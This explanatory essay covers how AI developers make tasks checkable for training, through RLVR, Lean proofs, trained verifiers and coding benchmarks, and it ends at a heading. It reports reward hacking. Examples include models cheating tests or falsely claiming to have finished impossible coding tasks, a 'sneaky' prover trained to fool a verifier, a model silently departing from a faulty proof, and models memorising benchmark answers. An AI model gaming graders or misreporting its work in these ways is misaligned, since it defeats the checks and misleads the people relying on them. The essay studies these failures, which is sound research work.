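# Turning hard-to-verify tasks into easy-to-verify ones for language models

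## What makes a task hard to verify, and why it matters

Verification means deciding whether a piece of work is good. It matters for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train and test them largely by checking their output. Some output is easy to check. A computer can compare an answer with the correct one, or run a piece of code and check the result, in a fraction of a second. A task is hard to verify when its output is slow, expensive or contentious to judge, or when there is no agreed standard of success. For example, a research direction can take a decade to produce results, and a good business strategy can fail because of an unexpected recession. Experts will argue about both in the meantime.

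Models have improved faster on work that is easy to check. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* contrasts engineering successes, such as moving a large software project to a new programming language in a week, with frontier models' weak results on original research done from start to finish. The standard explanation is that the main training method favours tasks on which good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. The essay cautions that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of what current models are good at as because of the task itself. If the standard explanation is even roughly right, one way to get better models for research, strategy or safety work is to find something in that work that a machine can check.

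### Checking and producing

A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidate digits against the constraints. Checking a finished grid takes a minute or two and no skill, since the checker only looks for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, because a fluent writer can produce a page of confident claims in an hour and a reader may need a day in a library to confirm them all. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives both examples and calls this difference in effort the asymmetry of verification. For some other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer is about as much work as producing it.

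How easy a task is to check also depends on what information the checker has. Anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem with an answer key, but *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that marking it without one is almost as hard as solving it, since the final number alone gives very little evidence of whether it is right. The essay calls answer keys and ready-made test cases privileged information. Somebody has to do the hard work of producing it once, in advance, and after that each check takes very little effort. Most methods for making hard tasks checkable try to do this hard work early.

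### Why a quick check is a source of training data

The training method in question is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The steps, as *ReSyn* (2026) sets them out, are simple:

1. The developer collects questions and attaches to each one a grader, meaning an automatic procedure that scores an output. The grader might compare the output with a stored answer or run a small program.
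2. The model receives a question and writes several answers to it.
3. The grader gives each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers like those that scored 1 become more likely and answers like those that scored 0 become less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with another question.

No one has to write an example answer or read the model's output, so more computing power can produce more feedback. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report that introduced the name RLVR, used 29,946 prompts. About half were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a short program could check, such as a word limit. In its experiments on the school problems, the model went through the same 7,473 questions about 13 times, producing new answers to grade each time.

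The gains were modest and mostly on the kinds of tasks that had graders. The smaller of the two models in the main comparison, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition mathematics. Its average over all the benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Developers have since extended the method to longer jobs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes custom scripts that grade command-line work by inspecting the files a model leaves behind, validating the values it computed or measuring how fast its program runs.

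### Verifier's law

Wei generalises from this to what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth). A check takes seconds (fast), and many checks can run at once (scalable). The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality (low noise). And the check can rank solutions by quality, not just pass or fail them (continuous reward). One of his examples, which meets all five conditions, is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve system attacked this problem by proposing candidates, measuring them and building on the best.

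The law is a rule of thumb, since nobody has defined a unit of verifiability that would make "proportional" precise. Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that practically all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also notes that a benchmark failing those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The law's stronger form, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, depends heavily on what "solvable" means. If all of a model's attempts at a question score 0, step 4 above has no better attempt to favour, however good the grader is.

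The law identifies the mechanism well. Each condition describes something RLVR needs to run at scale, and a task can fail any of them separately.

### Where the difficulty comes from

In the simplest case, a competent person could judge the work, but it would take them hours, as with the essay or a long piece of unfamiliar code. Paying for more of this checking solves the problem, at least in principle, and so does anything that helps the person check faster.

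Delay is harder to fix with money. Someone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing it on a general population takes years. That is too slow for a training run, which needs many thousands of such answers.

Noise can also make a task hard to verify, because the outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the work even once it is known. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a company in which 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that fails if any part fails. If the product launches and does not work, a worker who built one connector does not know, even in hindsight, whether he did his job properly, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

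Experts may also disagree. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for models, proposes a test for this: two experts read the task description and separately write a checking procedure, and the task is well specified if any solution that passes one procedure would pass the other. "Make this game more fun" fails this test badly, and the guide says to reject such tasks. Disagreement also adds noise to training. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that when rewards come from human preferences, the same answer to the same question gets different rewards from different annotators, with a variance proportional to how much they disagree. Averaging over more annotators reduces this noise but does not show which of two camps of experts is right.

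Finally, a grader may have no access to ground truth, meaning an answer it can treat as correct. For example, nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI system would behave well when it had the chance to do serious harm, even though that question has an answer.

A task can depend on human opinion and still be easy to verify. *LLM verification* (2025) separates properties whose ground truth lies in human judgement, which are easy to verify because one can ask people, from properties whose ground truth lies out in the world, which are hard to verify. For example, asking readers can establish whether a joke amuses them, but not whether a drug works.

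Work on AI safety now commonly uses a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum between the two, an idea it takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to write down how they do it. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because the judges then make the same mistake and adding more of them does not help. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous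 aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists eventually learned from experiments that they were wrong. A field has no equivalent protection if it lacks such experiments or if even one error would be unacceptable.

### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Much of the hope for supervising capable AI systems rests on the idea that people can judge work they could not have done themselves. Leike makes the case for this in the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a model writes an entire code base, people will miss subtle bugs in it. But if a second model points to a suspected bug, a person can check that one claim far more easily than they could have found the bug.

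Wentworth disagrees, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he attributes most of his differences with Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, to this question. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find it bad in some way that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers do not notice such flaws, manufacturers have no reason to spend money fixing them. He thinks AI work on alignment would go wrong for the same reason, because people who do not know what to look for will accept work with important flaws that are not obvious. He puts the probability that Christiano is basically right on this at about zero.

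One commenter objected that Wentworth's post attacked the wrong claim. As this commenter understood it, Christiano's side holds that, under many important conditions, evaluating a thing of a given complexity takes less work than making one. This can be true even if refrigerators have hidden flaws. A buyer who spends an afternoon choosing a refrigerator will miss flaws that a year of study would reveal, but will still end up with a much better refrigerator than one built at home.

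Another argument drew on computer science, where the class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these are slow to solve, which seems to support the optimists. Wentworth answered that most real problems are not in NP. For example, he could not write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, by his own long-term values, would pass, because he does not understand those values well enough. A commenter replied that this played on two senses of "problem", since nobody can state the choice of a refrigerator as a computational problem at all, let alone a hard one. That seems right, but it hardly helps the optimists, because so much valuable work can't be stated as a computational problem either.

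In some mathematical cases, producing a solution is easier than verifying one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. A customer can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued similarly that a code reviewer who can't follow a piece of code can ask for an explanation or a simpler version, so the real danger is code he is confident about but has misjudged. The commenter expected this to be rare with a good reviewer, but granted that bugs still slip through.

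Checking a task can take a tenth of the effort of doing it, yet the check can still be too unreliable for training a model. Its usefulness for training depends on how often it passes bad work and whether anything is increasing that rate.

### Ways of making a task checkable

People who want to train or test a model on a hard-to-verify task can make the task easier to verify in six main ways. They can translate the work into a formal language, as mathematicians do when they write a proof for Lean, a program that checks each step of the reasoning. They can write tests that specify in advance what software must do. They can split one large judgement into a rubric, a list of separately gradable criteria that are usually weighted and written for that one task. Protocols such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, split the judgement further. They can choose a single metric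 to measure success. They can ask the model a question about the past whose outcome is known to the grader but hidden from the model. Or they can build a simulation and see how the model's decisions turn out in it.

These techniques address different difficulties, and none of them creates ground truth where there was none. Formal languages and tests mostly reduce the effort of checking. Replaying the past removes delay. A simulation does too, and it can be run many times to average out some of the luck. Rubrics reduce disagreement, because experts who cannot agree on whether an answer is good may well agree on whether it mentions a particular risk. A metric ends disagreement by stipulating what counts as good, which is convenient but can be badly wrong.

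### What an imperfect grader lets through

Graders pass some bad work and reject some good work. When good work is rare, even a fairly accurate grader can pass more bad work than good. Suppose a model produces 1,000 research ideas, of which 5% are good, and a grader judges 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones correctly. It passes 45 of the 50 good ideas and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so only 45 of the 140 ideas that pass, about 32%, are good.

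Catching every good idea would raise the figure only to 34% (50 out of 145). Cutting the share of bad ideas that pass from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 83%. Adding another grader with the same error rates as the first would do nearly as well, at 81%, if the two graders' mistakes were independent. If both graders are copies of the same language model, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the improvement will be much smaller.

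The 32% is the figure that matters to someone who wants to use the ideas, but the same grading errors do less harm in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a grader with two error rates, one for accepting incorrect answers and one for rejecting correct ones. With the rates above, a good answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but good answers still earn more, so the model should still improve, only more slowly. If the developer knows both rates, subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing the result by 0.8 restores the averages to 1 and 0. The paper derives two corrections from its model of the errors, and both improved training with artificial noise and with noise from real graders.

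This reassurance holds only if the grader's error rates stay constant. They may shift during training, because the model's outputs change in response to the grader. If the grader reliably passes a particular kind of bad answer, training rewards that kind of answer and the model produces more of it.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A grader nearly always measures a proxy, a checkable quantity that stands in for what people really want. Passing tests stands in for working software, and citations stand in for scientific importance. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The proxy and the real aim go together in ordinary conditions, but optimizing hard for the proxy leads to cases where it improves and the real aim doesn't. When a model raises its grader's score without doing the intended work any better, researchers call it reward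 hacking.

A mild form of the problem turned up in the first RLVR experiments. *Tulu 3* penalised the model during training for drifting away from its starting point. With a weaker penalty, the model drifted further and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell, although in one comparison the model that had drifted furthest had the highest average. Cruder behaviour has appeared since. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, according to developers' own figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that bad behaviour in current models comes primarily from the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, which rewards work that scores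 well with the grader. That is an informed guess about training runs that outsiders cannot inspect, but it fits the mechanism.

Developers do screen tasks for reward hacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how developers gave an AI agent a full taxonomy of known reward hacks, told it to try them on the graders, and discarded every task on which it succeeded. They also discarded tasks that a strong model could not solve in a set number of attempts. This screening can only catch the hacks that the agent finds, and a more capable model may find others. It also probably makes the training set more lopsided, because the tasks with the loosest graders are the most likely to be removed, and those are often the ones where nobody could say exactly what good work looks like.

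## Mathematical proofs: from expert referees to machine checking

A valid proof settles whether a mathematical statement is true, but a long proof is hard to verify. The writer leaves out steps that a specialist should be able to fill in, so only specialists can referee the proof, and a long one can occupy them for months. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) points out that mathematicians have for centuries decided what is true by consensus. A program such as Lean can do most of the referee's work if someone first rewrites the proof in a language the program can read.

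### How Lean checks a proof

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its statement fits on one line of Lean, and a proof takes three more:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

1. The first line is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, a and b, assumes that both are even, and claims that a + b is even. Lean's mathematical library defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r.
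2. The second and third lines unpack the assumptions. Since a is even, it equals r + r for some number r, and b likewise equals s + s.
3. The last line offers r + s as the number that gives a + b when added to itself. The word "omega" calls a routine that works out the arithmetic.
4. Lean expands these lines into elementary logical steps, and a small core program, the kernel, compares each step with a fixed set of rules.
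5. If every step follows the rules, Lean accepts the proof. If the writer had offered r + s + 1 in the last line, Lean would have reported an error there.

Who wrote the proof and how convincing it sounds don't affect whether Lean accepts it. A writer can still leave a gap by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. Both are easy to find by searching the code, and neither is normally allowed in a finished proof.

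### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean will accept a proof that a − b ≥ 0 for all natural numbers a and b. Its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 rather than −1. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, since there are none.

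A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. This takes seconds for the theorem above, but a theorem about fluid flow requires an expert, who still spends far less time than they would refereeing the whole proof. Some projects give part of this job to language models. The TauCetiProject, which collects mathematics written in Lean, instructs its AI reviewers to look for wrongly formalized and vacuous statements. These reviewers can make mistakes, while the kernel practically never does, but they have much less text to judge than if they had to check the whole proof.

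Lean also does not check whether a theorem is new or worth proving, so it will accept a proof of something as trivial as 1 + 1 = 2.

### Training on formal proofs

Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, which makes it an ideal grader for RLVR. But few problems were available in Lean, because mathematicians write nearly everything in English. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its system AlphaProof by first using a language model to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, and training reinforced the attempts that Lean accepted. The design borrows from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

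Many of those 80 million statements must have been poor translations. This does little harm in training, because a model can still practice on a mistranslated problem, and Lean can still correctly check any proof of it. But a poor translation matters a great deal when someone wants the answer to the original question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

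AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and their combined score matched a silver medallist's (Google DeepMind, 2024). The researchers acknowledged that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

### The 722 manuscripts

Two years later, OpenAI was using Lean to check new mathematics. On 1 August 2026 it published ten results on problems that, by its account, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes how each came with a formal proof, and Quartz (2026) reported that the code contained no "sorry". The complaints that followed were about things Lean does not check. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians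 were unhappy with the company's approach. The magazine also judged OpenAI's model to be far behind humans in academic rigour.

The next big release was much larger and much less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that the company would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning in OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

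OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, which depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems.

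Outsiders could not work nearly that fast. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to turn out correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious ones, among the results without Lean proofs.

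Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, so there were many failures. When most attempts fail, even a fairly accurate grader accepts a worrying number of incorrect ones. Lean practically removes that worry for the results it covers, but readers have to rely on whatever process selected the others.

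On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and asked outside experts to examine two of them. One was a disproof, accompanied by a Lean proof, of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts examining it, who include two of the hypothesis's originators, stressed that their involvement did not certify the result. The other was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, is well defined. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld it while a committee of five physicists checked the proof.

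### When the Lean proof and the English proof differ

A Lean proof can be valid while the English proof published beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change and returned a Lean proof that compiled.

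This happens because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and that test doesn't check whether the code follows the original argument. If the original is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Code that compiles is therefore excellent evidence that the theorem is true but poor evidence that the written proof is right.

The same thing happened with the prominent Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives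 of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and the three mathematicians say they are not claiming it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma, because Lean has checked only the weaker version.

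Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out a procedure that works on every text, but people can still compare a particular paper with a particular piece of code. When the three asked GPT-6 Astra about specific passages, it pointed out each of the two discrepancies in under four minutes, although confirming them by hand was slow.

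Mathematicians also need proofs they can understand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who read the October manuscripts, called some of them AI slop, according to Infobae. Formal proofs of the same theorems would not have helped him follow the ideas.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

OpenAI had already worked on this problem with much easier mathematics. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a strong model, the prover, to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's.

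The training alternated between the two models. First the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then the prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned the highest reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's next round of training, so earlier tricks stopped working and the prover needed new ones.

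The tricks became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and her father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. In a solution from the third round, all the multiplication is correct, but Shawna's age is calculated as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3, which gives 75 for the father's age.

The experiment also tested people who had limited time to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get the right answer nearly doubled their errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). As the game went on, by contrast, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, though less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The benefit carried over from a weak model to people, which is encouraging because nobody had trained the prover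 on human judgements of clarity.

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone, a loss that the paper calls a legibility tax. The method also needed problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one dataset. A new theorem has no answer key, so extending the idea to research would require a verifier that can judge the reasoning itself.

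### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a verifier of this kind. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and predicts the score. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, so it receives a reward of 0.5 if it gives 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof.

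A verifier could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults it lists. The mathematicians therefore graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms too, and the team trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing faults would lower the reward. The meta-verifier's average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. That rise probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the verifier had been trained to satisfy the meta-verifier.

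The team then trained a proof-writing model against the verifier. The model must also grade its own proofs. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the model calls it perfect. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

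As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every criticism. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof gets the low score that came with them. If it confirms none of the criticisms, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The paper reports that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

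For the hardest contests, the model started with 64 proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the top-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Chinese olympiad, it solved four problems and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor.

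These results are strong evidence that a trained verifier can guide a model to correct proofs of contest problems. Every problem that the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. But those checks all came from one model, so an error it cannot detect could pass all of them. Research proofs are also longer and more specialised than contest proofs. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026 and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

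## Software: code that passes the tests and fails review

Programmers check much of their work with tests, short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the correct one. For example, a test for a function that extracts part of a text might request the first three characters of "hello" and check that the function returns "hel". A computer can run hundreds of such tests in seconds, so coding tasks suit RLVR well. But tests check only the cases that somebody thought to write down, whereas Lean checks every step of a proof.

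Tests also leave out much of what a reviewer looks for. On an open-source project, a contributor submits a change as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads it and either merges it into the code base or asks for changes. Maintainers care whether the code works, whether the next programmer will understand it, whether it duplicates something the project already has, and whether it comes with documentation and tests.

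### The same code, graded by tests and by people

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two kinds of judgement in August 2025. Its *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the tasks to an agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands by itself. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR then graded the agent's code with tests that the developers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had not seen.

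The code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff also read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. They counted the attempts with each kind of defect:

| Defect | Passed the tests (4 attempts) | Failed the tests (11 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
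| Too few tests of the agent's own | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed any |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

Apart from defects in the core function, defects were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. Four attempts are too few to be sure of this, but it is unsurprising, since a test of what a function returns can't detect missing documentation. The agent was told to run any formatting checks the project had, but 11 of the 15 attempts still had formatting or typing errors.

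One task was to write a function that splits text into visible characters, so that a family emoji, which a computer stores as several characters, counts as one. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it did not use an existing library function that would have done part of the job. It also contained redundant checks and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate for the four passing attempts was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a person had taken to do a task from scratch, though METR calls these estimates very rough.

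Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards. The same defects would matter much less in a script that one person uses for a week. METR also used a basic agent and thinks that better instructions could help close the gap.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR's staff didn't maintain either project, and they knew that a model had written the code. A larger study fixed both problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem works as follows:

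1. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code as it stood before anyone fixed it.
2. The model writes a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code.
3. The grader runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to see whether the patch solves the problem.
4. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to see whether the patch has broken anything else.
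5. The patch counts as correct if it passes every test. The model never sees the tests.

METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they weren't told which patches people had written. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

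To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers rejected the human patches because of noise or taste. That seems mostly right, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR applied this lower bar to the models' patches too, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

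Reviewers rejected some patches for bad style and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the original fault, even though the patches had passed every test. The reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of them passed the tests and failed review only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

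METR also estimated the length of the tasks each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it was based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench problems are short and METR had to extrapolate, but a difference that large is unlikely to be an accident.

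The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But METR also made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the one defect that all four passing attempts had shared in 2025.

### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and the maintainers judged a patch valid for only one problem. OpenAI found many more faulty tests when it examined the problems that models often failed.

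OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company's o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82, which is 59.4% of the audited problems and about 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark's problems were flawed.

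The audit and METR's check can both be right. METR's maintainers judged particular patches, and a test that would reject some correct patches can still give the right result on an incorrect one.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description didn't. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

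A model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning identified the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. The company concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, stopped reporting them, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

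SWE-bench Pro had similar flaws. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks (27.4% of all 731) to be broken, and a separate team of software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. These counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

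Some of the broken tasks were too lenient rather than too strict. For 9.4% of the 731 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would let incomplete work through. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, although by the lower count only 72.6% were sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. Lenient tests may help explain this, and the model may also have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

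### Why cheap checks help twice

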